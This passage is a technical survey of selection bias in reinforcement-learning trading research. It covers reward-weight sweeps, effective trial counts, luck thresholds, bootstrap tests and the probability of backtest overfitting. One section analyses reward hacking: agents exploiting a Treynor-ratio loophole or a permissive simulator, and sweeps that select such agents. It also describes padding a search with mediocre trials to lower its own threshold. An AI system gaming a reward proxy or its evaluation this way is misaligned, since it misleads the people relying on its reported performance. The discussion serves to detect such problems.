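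Two recent studies of language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning include small comparisons between the checkpoint with the best validation score and the last checkpoint. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best-validation checkpoint completed 61.2% of new tasks and the last checkpoint completed 61.9%. In *DUET* (2026), the checkpoint chosen by validation scored 52.2 and the last checkpoint, after a fixed 50 rounds, scored 53.1. Both differences are smaller than the stated errors.

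## What does a sweep over reward weights and hyperparameters add?

Each reward setting adds a trial if the researcher could have selected its agent for having the best backtest, but not if the setting was fixed in advance. Researchers often present reward weights as an investor's preferences but then choose them by performance, so readers can't always tell which case applies.

### How a weight changes the trader

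A typical composite reward for day t is

r_t = g_t − a·D_t − b·V_t − c·k_t

where g_t is the portfolio's return before costs, D_t is its drawdown, V_t is the variance of its recent returns (volatility squared) and k_t is the day's trading cost. The researcher chooses the weights a, b and c.

The agent learns only from the total, so the weights determine which trades are worth making. Suppose a type of trade earns 0.15% on average and costs 0.1%, and the other penalties are zero. With c = 1, each such trade adds 0.05% to the reward, so the agent learns to make it. With c = 2, each such trade subtracts 0.05%, so the agent learns to avoid it. The two agents then trade on different days, so luck also affects their results differently.

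The variance weight b mainly changes the size of the position. Suppose a stock has an expected excess return of 6% a year and a volatility of 20%. An agent that keeps a share x of its money in the stock has an expected reward of 0.06x − b·0.04x², which is highest at x = 0.75/b. It invests 75% of its money if b = 1 and 25% if b = 3. The first agent earns three times the excess return, but both have a Sharpe ratio of 0.3 because return and volatility shrink together. A sweep over b therefore adds real choices if the researcher picks the highest total return, but almost none if the researcher picks the highest Sharpe ratio. Changing the drawdown or cost weight usually alters the timing of trades, so it changes the Sharpe ratio as well.

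### Preferences and choices by backtest

An investor who can't afford large losses may ask for a heavy drawdown penalty before anyone trains an agent. That weight is part of the task and adds no trial. If a researcher instead trains agents with light, medium and heavy penalties and publishes the one with the best Sharpe ratio, the published result is the best of three trials.

Few investors know whether they want b to be 1 or 3, so a researcher can instead choose the weight that produces the volatility an investor asks for, such as 10% a year. This uses past data but adds little luck, because volatility can be estimated to within about 5% of its value from a year of daily returns, and the estimate is barely related to whether the average return was lucky. Choosing a weight by its drawdown is riskier, because lucky returns also make the drawdown smaller.

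In *Plan Before You Trade*, Go, Deb and Banerjee (2026) describe their risk weight, λ, as a preference but choose it by backtest. Their system, FinPILOT, adjusts a trained agent before each trade. It simulates 512 possible price paths around a forecast, then changes the agent's policy to increase the average simulated return minus λ times the downside deviation, a measure of how far the worse outcomes fall below the average. λ acts only at this stage, because the original training rewards profit alone.

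Go and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 for λ and kept the value with the highest Sortino ratio (mean return divided by downside deviation) in the validation year. That counts as three trials on the validation year. If the three settings were equally good and their luck was independent, the best would look about 0.85 standard deviations better than average. The choice adds no trials on the test year, because they fixed λ before scoring it.

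In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (Srivastava, Aryan and Singh, 2025), it is unclear whether the weights are preferences or choices. The paper defines the reward as

R = w₁·(annual return) − w₂·(downside deviation) + w₃·(differential return) + w₄·(Treynor ratio)

The differential return is the average daily lead over a benchmark, divided by beta, which measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. The Treynor ratio is the annual excess return divided by beta. Srivastava and colleagues trained PPO agents on a grid of weights that sum to one and compared the agents on historical data. They present the weights as a way to express investors' preferences, but they don't report which weights produced their published results or how they chose those weights. They also don't report the number of runs, the seeds or a split between training and test data,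 so readers can't calculate a luck threshold for the results.

### How grids grow

The paper doesn't give the grid's step size, but a fine grid of four weights is always large. With steps of 0.1, each setting divides ten tenths among the four weights. This is like placing three dividers in a row of ten tokens. The row has 13 positions, and there are (13 × 12 × 11)/(3 × 2 × 1) = 286 ways to choose three of them for the dividers. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the researcher also tries four learning rates and five seeds and may keep any single run:

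| Step size | Weight settings | K(N) | Runs with learning rates and seeds | K(N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 35 | 2.14 | 700 | 3.15 |
| 0.10 | 286 | 2.88 | 5,720 | 3.72 |
| 0.05 | 1,771 | 3.41 | 35,420 | 4.16 |

Adding a fifth reward weight would increase the number of settings from 286 to 1,001. Over a two-year backtest, the best of 286 independent agents with no skill should have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.04, and the best of 5,720 should have one of about 2.63.

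These figures are upper limits, because neighbouring weights tend to train similar agents. In the reward used by Srivastava and colleagues, many of the settings may be almost identical. Suppose a portfolio earns 20% a year, leads its benchmark by 5% a year, and has a beta of 1 and a daily downside deviation of 1%. If the risk-free rate is zero, the annual return and the Treynor ratio are both 0.20. The other two terms are daily, so the downside deviation is only 0.01 and the differential return is 0.0002. With equal weights, the annual return and Treynor ratio together are 40 times as large as the risk penalty, and moving weight between them changes nothing when beta is 1. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that users may rescale the terms but don't mention doing so in their own experiments.

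A random search lets researchers choose how many settings to try, however many weights and hyperparameters vary. The Concordia team, for example, drew 180 configurations for each algorithm and asset. Srivastava and colleagues suggest Bayesian optimization as an alternative to their grid, using earlier scores to decide which weights to try next. Every scored setting still counts as a trial, and the search may try many settings close to one that scored well only by luck.

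Ordinary hyperparameters add trials in the same way. For each algorithm, Go and colleagues compared 36 settings, combining three batch sizes, three network widths and four learning rates. They tuned five algorithms separately for two markets and three test years, which makes 30 grids and at least 1,080 runs. They chose each setting by total return in the validation year, then retrained it with five seeds and reported the average, so the seeds are repeat measurements. The tuning gives FinPILOT no unfair advantage over the original agents, because both start each test with the same trained network.

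A later experiment in the same paper shows how much a choice on the test window could have added. FinPILOT's step size controls how far each adjustment moves the policy. Go and colleagues used 0.01 for all their main results and afterwards tried four other values on the same test years:

| Step size | Average Sharpe gain, US stocks | Average Sharpe gain, currencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
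| 0.003 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 (main results) | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.41 |

Each figure is the average improvement over the original agents across five algorithms and three years. Reporting the best step size for currencies would have nearly doubled the gain, from 0.22 to 0.41. Some of that difference may be real, since the best step size could depend on the market, but the test years alone aren't enough to tell how much. Go and colleagues report that they did not use this experiment to choose any setting.

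### When a language model writes the reward

The size of a grid is known before the search begins. A search that uses a language model can generate new reward terms as well as new weights, so the researcher has to count the designs that the software actually scored.

In *GIFT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes extra inputs for a PPO agent and adds terms to its reward, such as penalties for drawdown or turnover. The software trains an agent on past data with each design, and the model uses a summary of the results to write the next designs. The default search tries three designs in each of five rounds, for a total of 15. If all were equally good and their luck were independent, the best would still look about 1.8 standard deviations better than average on the data used for the search.

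Wu and colleagues freeze the winning design before attaching it to a new agent, so the search adds no trials to the test. They let the agent adapt on the early part of the test window and score it on the rest. Across six portfolios of US stocks and six periods between December 2020 and December 2023, the winning design had a higher Sharpe ratio than plain PPO in 35 of 36 comparisons, with an average lead of 0.40.

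Selection among the 15 designs can't explain this lead, but other choices might have contributed. The research team also chose the library of risk rules, the prompts and the size of the search, and any of these they revised after seeing test results would count as further trials. If the language model's training text extended past 2023, it may also have included accounts of what worked in those markets during the test periods. Neither freezing the design before the test nor counting the 15 designs would rule this out.

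### Choosing the headline metric afterwards

A researcher who has trained all the agents can still choose how to rank them. Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, compared two agents that trade the euro against the dollar. One could choose among ten actions, including adding to a position or closing part of it, and the other among three:

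| Actions available | Sharpe ratio | Total return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 0.765 | 57.1% | 2.3% |
| Three | 2.433 | 33.2% | 0.3% |

The ten-action agent has the higher return, and the three-action agent does better on the other two measures. Saidd reports all three measures and describes the result as a trade-off. A researcher who chose the metric after seeing the table could have called either agent the better one.

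Suppose a new design is exactly as good as the old one, so it has a 50% chance of leading on any one metric. If the differences on two metrics are normally distributed with a correlation of ρ, the chance that the new design leads on at least one of them is

3/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

This is 75% if the metrics are independent and 60% if their correlation is 0.8. With three metrics whose pairwise correlations are 0.8, it is 65%. The effect on a large sweep is smaller. Ranking 286 agents by two metrics gives at most 572 chances of a high score, which raises K from 2.88 to at most 3.09.

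Srivastava and colleagues use different headline metrics for different stocks. For Nvidia, they compare a peak profit of 42% for their agent with 38% for rival strategies. They also use peak profit for Costco, but they give an annual return and a Sharpe ratio for Broadcom and a compound growth rate for Netflix. Peak profit is especially flattering because it is the profit at the best moment of the backtest, even if the strategy later loses everything. A strategy with no skill and a volatility of 30% a year should reach a peak profit of more than 20% within a year.

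Counting wins over many metrics can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Wu and colleagues report that GIFT won 160 of 180 comparisons with plain PPO. The 180 comparisons come from only 36 pairs of backtests, each scored on five metrics. Three of the metrics, the Sharpe, Sortino and Calmar ratios, divide return by some measure of risk, so a lucky return improves all three. The pairs also overlap in time, because the six portfolios share the same six market periods.

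### Did the reward help, or the seed?

Saidd divided the currency agents' reward into 11 components, including profit after costs, a bonus for holding profitable positions, and penalties for drawdown, volatility and frequent trading. The weights were fixed before the main experiments. Profit had a weight of 1.00, the drawdown penalty 0.05 and the volatility penalty 0.01. Saidd then compared seven versions of the reward, starting with profit alone and progressively adding components:

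| Version | Sharpe ratio | Total return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 (profit alone) | 0.412 | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| r2 | 0.237 | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| r3 | 0.638 | 41.2% | 5.4% |
| r4 | 0.687 | 43.2% | 5.7% |
| r5 | 0.589 | 41.7% | 4.1% |
| r6 | 0.410 | 24.6% | 7.7% |
| r7 (all components) | 0.765 | 57.1% | 2.3% |

Saidd attributes the uneven results to interactions among the components, but each version had only one run, with seed 42, so the seed could have produced the same pattern. The seven Sharpe ratios have a mean of 0.534 and a standard deviation of 0.187. The best is 1.24 standard deviations above the mean, slightly less than the 1.35 typical for the best of seven draws from a single normal distribution. The results therefore look much as they would if none of the components mattered, although real effects could produce the same spread.

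Another experiment in the paper suggests that these results may be unstable. It tested whether agents should be allowed to add to winning positions, losing positions, both or neither. The agent that could add to both had a Sharpe ratio of 0.355 and a return of 13%. Saidd kept the core settings fixed across experiments unless an experiment was designed to change them. If those settings include the reward, this agent had the same configuration as r7, yet their Sharpe ratios differ by 0.41, more than the gap of 0.35 between r1 and r7. Both used seed 42, so something other than the seed must have differed.

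The published Sharpe ratios may also be on the wrong scale. For r7, Saidd gives an annual return of 14.8% and a volatility of 4.1%, which imply a ratio of about 3.6, not the published 0.765. Annualising hourly returns as if they were daily would cause an error of about this size, but it would not change the ranking of the seven versions.

All these results come from the training data, so they measure how well each agent fitted the past. Saidd discloses both this and the use of a single seed, and makes no claim about performance on new data.

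The effect of GIFT's reward terms is also uncertain. When Wu and colleagues removed them for the technology portfolio, the average Sharpe ratio over six test periods fell by 0.13 and the maximum drawdown rose by about three percentage points, but the Calmar ratio (annual return divided by maximum drawdown) improved slightly. The published returns and ratios imply that each period lasted about 104 trading days. With periods this short, the difference between the two versions' average Sharpe ratios would have a sampling error of about 0.2 even if their returns had a correlation of 0.95, so the fall of 0.13 is weak evidence that the reward terms helped.

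### Selection luck and reward hacking

Srivastava and colleagues argue that rewarding an agent for a single measure, such as return or the Sharpe ratio, can lead to reward hacking, where the agent scores well in a way its designer did not intend. They propose their composite reward as a remedy.

The paper's reward may have a loophole, because the Treynor ratio divides by beta. If the risk-free rate is zero, an agent that earns 10% a year with a beta of 1 has a Treynor ratio of 0.10. One that earns 2% with a beta of 0.02 has a ratio of 1.0, ten times as high for a fifth of the profit. The paper argues that the reward stays within limits by assuming that beta is at least about 0.3. But its agents can buy, sell short or stay out of the market, so their beta can be close to zero.

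An agent can also exploit the simulator. Saidd warns that simplified simulators can produce policies that are "profitable only because the simulator is permissive". To prevent this, Saidd's simulator charges trading costs, fills each order at the next hour's opening price and closes the positions of an account that has lost too much.

A sweep resembles reward hacking because both optimize a proxy, and a stronger search can widen the gap between the proxy and the real goal. Training adjusts an agent to increase a reward that stands in for what the designer wants, while a researcher uses a sweep to select an agent with a higher backtest score, which stands in for future performance. But a sweep can widen the gap even if no agent exploits anything, for example by selecting the luckiest of 286 agents that trade at random.

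The comparison fails when the agents trade on new data. An agent that has learned to exploit a simulator that fills every order at a favourable price will probably score well again in the same simulator with new prices, while the luckiest of the 286 random traders should score about zero. A longer test therefore reduces selection luck without correcting the simulator's flaw, and correcting the flaw doesn't reduce selection luck. Inspecting the trades may expose an exploit, but it may show nothing unusual about a lucky agent. An agent can also learn chance patterns in the training prices, which is an intermediate case because it can repeat its success on those prices but not on new ones.

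A sweep can also select for reward hacking. Suppose the backtest ignores trading costs and the researcher tries several values of the cost weight c. Agents trained with a low c will tend to score best because they trade often and the backtest charges them nothing. The researcher will probably choose one of them, and it will lose money to costs in a real account.

Researchers can catch some reward hacking by judging agents on a measure outside the reward. For example, an agent might earn a high reward by collecting a diversification bonus without making any money, which would be clear from its trading profit. But each reward setting the researcher could select or reject by this check still counts as a trial on the data used for the check.

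## How many independent trials are there among similar agents?

If 100 agents make nearly the same trades, they have far fewer than 100 independent chances of a lucky score. No single smaller number can replace the 100 in every calculation, because the right correction depends on how the agents resemble one another and how the researcher measured the spread of their scores.

### Why similar agents share their luck

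Agents trained on the same prices learn from the same chance patterns and often end up holding the same assets. If a stock they all own jumps during the test, all their scores rise. Pav shows that when daily Sharpe ratios are small, as they nearly always are in trading, the correlation between two agents' ratios is almost the same as the correlation between their daily returns. Researchers can therefore use the returns to measure how much luck the agents share.

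Shared luck raises or lowers the results of all similar agents together, so only the luck specific to each agent separates the best from the rest. Treating these agents as independent can therefore overstate the gain from picking the best. Researchers should subtract the benchmark before measuring correlations, because two long-only agents may look almost identical just because both follow the market.

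### When every pair is equally correlated

Suppose N unskilled agents have scores with a standard deviation of σ, and every pair has a correlation of ρ. Each score can be written as

score of agent i = σ·(√ρ·F + √(1−ρ)·eᵢ)

where F is the luck that all the agents share and eᵢ is the luck of agent i alone. All these terms are independent standard normal draws. The highest score belongs to the agent with the highest eᵢ, and F averages zero, so the expected maximum is

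√(1−ρ)·σ·K(N)

The shared term also cancels when the researcher compares the agents with one another. The variance measured across the trials, V, therefore estimates (1−ρ)σ² instead of σ². The usual threshold, √V·K(N), is already correct when N is the nominal number of trials, so a researcher who also reduces N corrects for the correlation twice.

A common way to reduce the count is Kish's formula, N/(1 + (N−1)ρ̄), where N is the number of agents and ρ̄ is the average correlation between pairs. For 100 agents with an average correlation of 0.5, it gives about two effective trials.

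| Standard deviation used | Number of trials used | Luck threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Measured across trials, 0.32 | 100 | 0.80 (correct) |
| Measured across trials, 0.32 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Theoretical, 0.45 | 100 | 1.13 |
| Theoretical, 0.45 | 2 | 0.23 |

The nominal count overstates luck only in the third row, where the theoretical variance ignores the correlation. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* used the nominal count with the theoretical variance. If its 545 trials had a correlation of 0.5, its annual threshold should have been about 2.9 instead of about 4.2. The size of the count mattered much less, because tripling it raises K by only about 10%, as when the study later deflated some exploratory portfolios for 1,620 trials.

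### Checkpoints inside runs, seeds inside configurations

Pav suggests that equal correlation between strategies may describe many strategy searches better than independence does. In a reinforcement-learning sweep, the correlations usually vary, because checkpoints from one run resemble one another more than they resemble checkpoints from other runs.

Suppose a sweep has M independent runs with m checkpoints each, and the scores of checkpoints from the same run have a correlation of ρ. A researcher could find the run with the most shared luck and then take its luckiest checkpoint. The best score overall must be at least as high, so the expected maximum is at least

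σ·(√ρ·K(M) + √(1−ρ)·K(m))

The expected maximum from luck alone is at most σ·K(M·m), the value for independent checkpoints. With M = 180 runs, m = 40 checkpoints each and a correlation of 0.9 between checkpoints from the same run, the lower and upper limits are 3.28σ and 3.78σ. The true value is about 3.3σ, the same as for roughly 1,150 independent agents. Counting only the 180 runs gives 2.73σ, so even very similar checkpoints noticeably raise the maximum expected from luck.

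Seeds within a configuration are often much less alike. In the earlier invented sweep of 30 configurations with five seeds each, differences between configurations accounted for 14% of the variance in scores, so the scores of two seeds of the same configuration correlated at only 0.14. Allowing for that correlation lowers the threshold for the best of the 150 runs by less than 0.01.

The measured variance V corrects for similarity less well when trials are clustered than when they are all equally correlated. Its average value is (1−ρ̄)σ², and the average correlation ρ̄ is tiny when there are many separate clusters. In the checkpoint example, ρ̄ is 0.005, so V is almost as large as it would be for independent checkpoints, and the threshold based on all 7,200 checkpoints is about 15% too high.

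### An upper limit for 852 portfolios

The search in *VST* produced 852 portfolios, whose Sharpe ratios in the period used to choose among them had a standard deviation of 0.42. K(852) is 3.21, and the paper puts the luck threshold at about 1.36. It treats this threshold as an upper bound because the portfolios are correlated, which is reasonable if they form clusters. If every pair were equally correlated, the standard deviation of 0.42 would already reflect the correlation, and 1.36 would be the expected maximum itself.

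A larger problem is that the threshold assumes an average ratio of zero. The developers argue that pure noise would not have produced the 20 portfolios they selected, which had ratios between 1.50 and 1.98. But 47 of the 852 portfolios had ratios above 1.36, which implies an average of about 0.69 if the ratios were roughly normal. Random variation around that average would put the best portfolio near 2.04 and the twentieth near 1.52, very close to what the search found. The 20 selected portfolios therefore don't stand out from the group, whether the group's average came from skill or from the market.

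The later holdout period is better evidence. The top 20 portfolios had a median ratio of 0.71 before trading costs, compared with −0.23 for all 852. Since the developers did not use the holdout to select portfolios, the 0.71 does not need to be deflated for the 852 trials. But they also report medians of 0.26 for the top five and 0.48 for the top ten, so quoting only the 0.71 means choosing the best of three cutoffs. Sixteen of the 20 had positive ratios, but if the portfolios have similar holdings, this is weaker support than 16 independent successes would be.

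### Estimating an effective number

Under Kish's formula from survey statistics, the average of N correlated scores is as precise as the average of N/(1 + (N−1)ρ̄) independent ones, where ρ̄ is the average correlation between pairs of scores. This equivalence does not hold for the highest score, because the highest score depends on the luck that the agents do not share.

Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix instead. Each eigenvalue λ measures how much of the agents' combined variation follows one of N uncorrelated patterns. The effective number of trials is (Σλ)²/Σλ², which equals N when all the patterns account for equal shares of the variation and 1 when a single pattern accounts for all of it. If every pair of agents has the same correlation ρ, the formula simplifies to N/(1 + (N−1)ρ²).

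López de Prado and Lewis (2018), in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, group the return series into clusters. They object to assuming a single average correlation because variants of one strategy tend to be much more alike than variants of different strategies. Their algorithm converts each correlation into a distance, √((1−ρ)/2), so that similar strategies are close together. It tries every number of clusters from two upwards and gives higher scores to groupings in which each strategy is much closer to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. It then regroups the clusters that fit worse than average.

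The table compares the three methods on two invented sweeps of 100 unskilled agents. The last row gives the number of independent agents that would have the same expected best score.

| Method | Every pair has a correlation of 0.5 | Ten groups of ten, 0.9 within groups and 0 between them |
|---|---|---|
| Kish's formula | 2 | 11 |
| Eigenvalues | 4 | 12 |
| Clustering | no real clusters to find | 10 |
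| Same expected best score | 16 | 25 |

All three methods understate the score that luck can produce, because the researcher can choose the best agent within a group. López de Prado and Lewis combine each cluster into one portfolio, calculate its Sharpe ratio and measure V across the clusters, which at least avoids pairing a reduced trial count with the wrong variance. But the resulting threshold suits a researcher who selects among cluster portfolios. In the second sweep, that threshold is about 1.57σ, while the best individual agent should score about 1.98σ by luck.

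*Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) reduced 2,304 trials to nine clusters. Its strategy had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.09, below the threshold of 0.11, and a DSR of 0.40. Counting all 2,304 trials, with the same variance, would raise the threshold to about 0.25 and lower the DSR to about 0.02. The strategy fails either way, but a stronger one could pass or fail depending on the clustering.

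Nikolopoulos tested the eigenvalue method on 500 simulated strategies with no skill. He selected the score furthest from zero in either direction, so shared luck always helps at one end and adds about 0.80·√ρ to the expected winner. The last column adds this amount to √(1−ρ)·K(500):

| Correlation between every pair | Effective number | Winner predicted from that number | Winner in the simulation | Winner predicted by equal-correlation formula |
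|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.8 | 1.34 | 2.56 | 2.55 |
| 0.80 | 1.6 | 1.01 | 2.07 | 2.08 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.07 | 1.10 |

The eigenvalue method worked well when each cluster consisted of exact copies. But with ten clusters and correlations of 0.6 or 0.8 within them, the simulated winner scored more than 30% above the prediction. The failure is therefore wider than Nikolopoulos describes, since he limits it to searches that amount to one noisy cluster.

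Nikolopoulos also tuned XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on data with nothing to predict. The 400 settings had an effective number of 2.9, yet the best score averaged 2.56, about what 50 independent strategies would produce. He attributes the excess to the method's capacity to fit noise, but correlation alone could explain it. With a pairwise correlation of 0.58, 400 strategies would have the same effective number and an expected best score of about 2.5.

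Researchers should apply whichever method they use to the strategies' returns. In another of Nikolopoulos's simulations, 1,000 sets of forecasts had correlations of 0.9 and an effective number of 1.24. When the strategies traded only on strong forecasts, they traded on different days, and the effective number rose to as much as 3.34. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* estimates the effective number from the strategies' parameters, which would be especially misleading for learning agents. Five seeds of one configuration would count as a single trial because their settings are identical, even when their results differ as widely as Djomo Goimba's did.

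### Tests that need no effective number

Bootstrap tests do not require an estimate of the number of independent trials. White's reality check, published in 2000, starts from a table of the agents' daily returns minus the benchmark's, with one row per day and one column per agent. The researcher subtracts each column's average, so that no agent beats the benchmark on average, and then builds artificial histories by drawing whole rows with a block bootstrap like Aarnio's. This preserves the correlations between agents because every agent gets the same days. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the best agent does at least as well as the best agent did in the real data.

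Adding an exact copy of an agent can't change the best result in any of these histories, so 100 copies have the same effect as one. Near-copies can raise the best result only to the extent that their luck differs.

Very poor agents can weaken White's test, because it subtracts their averages and so treats them as if they were as good as the benchmark. Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (2005) reduces their influence and divides each agent's average by its standard error, so a few volatile agents don't dominate. Romano and Wolf's stepwise test can identify several agents that beat the benchmark. It removes those that pass, then repeats the test on the rest with a lower threshold.

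These tests need the returns of every candidate, including the losers. Nikolopoulos objects that researchers who use machine learning often don't know all the alternatives they tried. The DSR has the same weakness. The tests also produce a p-value, so estimating the winner's true Sharpe ratio still requires a method such as shrinkage.

For a reinforcement-learning sweep with complete records, a bootstrap test is usually the better choice because it handles equal correlation, clusters and mixtures of the two without the researcher having to decide which applies.

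### A hundred strategies from a language model

Eray Gençay's *Can a search hold its own bar?* measured how similar the candidates in an automated search were. In each search, a language model proposes a trading strategy, software backtests it, and a second step reviews the result and guides the next proposal. The study doesn't train reinforcement-learning agents. Gençay ran 53 searches with two language models, and most searches tried about 100 strategies. Most used 453 US stocks, with a design period of 2017–2021 and an evaluation period of 2022–2025, while others used 39 exchange-traded funds.

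In 37 of the searches, the software certified a strategy only if its Sharpe ratio exceeded a luck threshold, which was recalculated after every trial. Thirty-six of these searches ended with no certified strategy. The 16 searches without a threshold all selected a strategy. In the evaluation period, the 95% confidence interval for every selected strategy's Sharpe ratio included zero. The one certified strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

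The searches found similar strategies with and without the threshold, so the threshold mainly changed what the software reported. The intervals typically extended about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, so moderate skill remained possible. Gençay planted no strategy with a real edge, so the study can't show how often the threshold rejects good ones.

He then compared the strategies' returns within each search:

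| Measure | Result per 100 or so trials |
|---|---|
| Kish's formula | 10 to 32 |
| Eigenvalue rank | 6 to 8 |
| Distinct hypotheses | 22 to 44 |

The abstract's "6 to 8 effectively independent return streams" is the eigenvalue figure. The Kish values imply average correlations of about 0.02 to 0.09, although in a typical search 42% to 69% of strategies had a correlation of at least 0.95 with an earlier one. The strategies evidently formed tight clusters that had little in common with each other. This kind of similarity barely lowers the measured variance, so the nominal count does make the threshold too strict. Gençay estimates that using the effective counts would lower the threshold by 0.19 to 0.36, but that reduction is probably too large if those counts understate luck here as they do in the simulations.

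### Lowering the threshold with mediocre runs

Gençay kept the nominal count because a reduced one would be easier to manipulate. Even with the nominal count, a search can lower its own threshold by adding mediocre strategies. He calls this variance dilution. A new trial with exactly the average score adds nothing to the squared deviations from the mean, but it increases the number they are divided by. This lowers √V by a fraction of about 1/(2N), while K(N) rises by only about 1/(2N·ln N). The net fall is

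(1/(2N))·(1 − 1/ln N)

At N = 20 this is about 1.7%. The exact K(N) gives about 1.4%. One such trial hardly matters, but many can. Suppose a researcher tests 20 configurations over four years, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The best has a Sharpe ratio of 1.2. The researcher then trains 80 more seeds of a mediocre configuration and counts each as a trial:

| Trials | √V | K(N) | Luck threshold | DSR of the winner |
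|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 configurations | 0.50 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| With 80 seeds whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 | 0.28 | 2.53 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| With 80 seeds that all have the average score | 0.22 | 2.53 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The winner and its backtest are the same in every row. The additional runs could only add chances of a high score, yet the calculated threshold falls by up to 42%. Adding seeds lowers the threshold whenever their standard deviation is below about 0.34. Yerra and Allam's PPO seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.10, could therefore lower the threshold for this sweep, while Djomo Goimba's, at 0.77, would raise it.

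Averaging each configuration's seeds before calculating N and V prevents this padding, because each configuration then counts once. A researcher can still add near-identical configurations, perhaps without meaning to dilute anything. Fine-tuning a mediocre design lowers the threshold, but fine-tuning one with an exceptional score usually raises it. Adding the same number of checkpoints to every run raises K and leaves V almost unchanged.

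Gençay tested two ways to keep the threshold from falling when 30 near-average, near-duplicate strategies were inserted into 12 recorded searches. With neither in place, the threshold fell every time, by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum value for V in advance reduced the median fall to 0.05. Never letting the threshold drop below its previous maximum prevented any fall.

The minimum's effectiveness depends on the value chosen. Gençay set it at 0.12, based on earlier searches. Sampling error alone gives independent strategies a variance of about 0.20 over five years, so padding could still lower their threshold by 23% before the minimum took effect. The rule against falling thresholds doesn't require choosing a value, but its result depends on the order of the trials. A few scattered scores early in a search can set a permanently high threshold. If duplicates are mixed in from the start,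 the threshold may never reach the level it should have had. The rule also requires a record of when each trial took place.

Stopping a search early left less opportunity to pad it with duplicate trials. Under one rule, Gençay's software ended a search once the threshold had matched or exceeded the best score for three consecutive trials. The live searches then stopped after eight or nine trials and used about a twelfth of the usual resources. In the padding test, the rule ended every search before it reached the duplicates.

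If a researcher doesn't need a moving threshold, a simpler defence is to use the theoretical variance with the nominal count. Extra runs can then only raise the threshold. It will be too high for agents whose chance results are strongly correlated, as in the equal-correlation example, where it was 1.13 instead of 0.80.

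## Can cross-validation across market periods detect an overfitted sweep?

Cross-validation can show that choosing the best backtest in a sweep works no better than choosing at random, but not that the chosen agent will make money. The usual measure is the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO), which estimates how often the agent that performs best on one part of the history falls below the median on the rest. Calculating PBO doesn't require an estimate of the number of independent trials.

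### From a table of returns to a PBO

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, estimate the PBO with a procedure they call combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV):

1. Build a table of returns with one column per trial and one row per period. Each row must cover the same dates in every column.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, S.
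3. Take half of the blocks and find the trial with the best Sharpe ratio, or other score, on them.
4. Rank all N trials on the other half, from 1 for the worst to N for the best. Divide the winner's rank by N + 1 to get its relative rank, ω.
5. Repeat for every way of choosing half of the blocks. The PBO is the share of splits in which ω is 0.5 or less.

Four blocks give six splits, 14 give 3,432 and 16 give 12,870. The example below has four blocks and three trials, scored by total return:

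| Trial | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 1% | −2% | 0% | 5% |
| B | 3% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 9% |
| C | −3% | −1% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Return on those blocks | Return on the other blocks | Place on the other blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 7% | −2% | Last |
| 1 and 3 | B | 5% | 4% | First |
| 1 and 4 | A | 6% | −1% | Last |
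| 2 and 3 | B | 4% | 5% | Second |
| 2 and 4 | B | 4% | 5% | First |
| 3 and 4 | C | 5% | −4% | Last |

The winner comes last in three of the six splits. In the fourth row it is the median, which counts as a failure under the usual rule, so the PBO is 4/6, or 67%. Counting only the splits where the winner falls strictly below the median would give 3/6, or 50%. Such ties matter less with more columns, and Bailey and colleagues recommend far more than ten.

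The PBO measures the reliability of the selection procedure rather than of the selected agent. A researcher would publish trial B because it has the highest total return, and B never finishes last out of sample after winning in sample. The PBO is high because A and C win in sample in the other three splits and then fail out of sample.

A large number of splits can also make the PBO estimate look more precise than it is. Bailey and colleagues put the error with 16 blocks at less than one percentage point, using a formula that assumes independent observations. But all the splits reuse the same returns, and prices from a different few years could change the PBO by much more than one percentage point.

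### What happens when agents differ only by luck

If the agents' returns differ only by independent luck, the agent that ranks first on one half of the data is equally likely to hold any rank on the other half. The expected probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is then about 50%, whether the sweep has 20 agents or 2,000.

Bailey and colleagues got nearly 100% when they simulated 100 unskilled strategies over 1,000 days, but this comes from how they built the data. They adjusted every strategy to have a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the full history, so any gain in one half had to be matched by a loss in the other. Real agents have no such constraint. They then gave one of the 100 strategies a positive ratio. The last column of the table estimates what the same simulations would show without the adjustment:

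| Sharpe ratio of the best strategy | PBO in the simulations | Expected PBO without the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% to 80% | about 44% |
| 2 | 10% to 20% | about 20% |

Adding an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 barely lowers the PBO, because half of the history is less than two years. In that time, the best of 99 unskilled agents should reach a Sharpe ratio of about 1.8 by chance and will usually beat the skilled agent.

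The method works better when many candidates share a real effect. The PBO was 55% on the random walk described earlier, where the best of 8,800 trading rules had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. Bailey and colleagues then simulated new prices with higher returns on the first five days of each month. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was similar, at 1.54, but the PBO fell to 13%.

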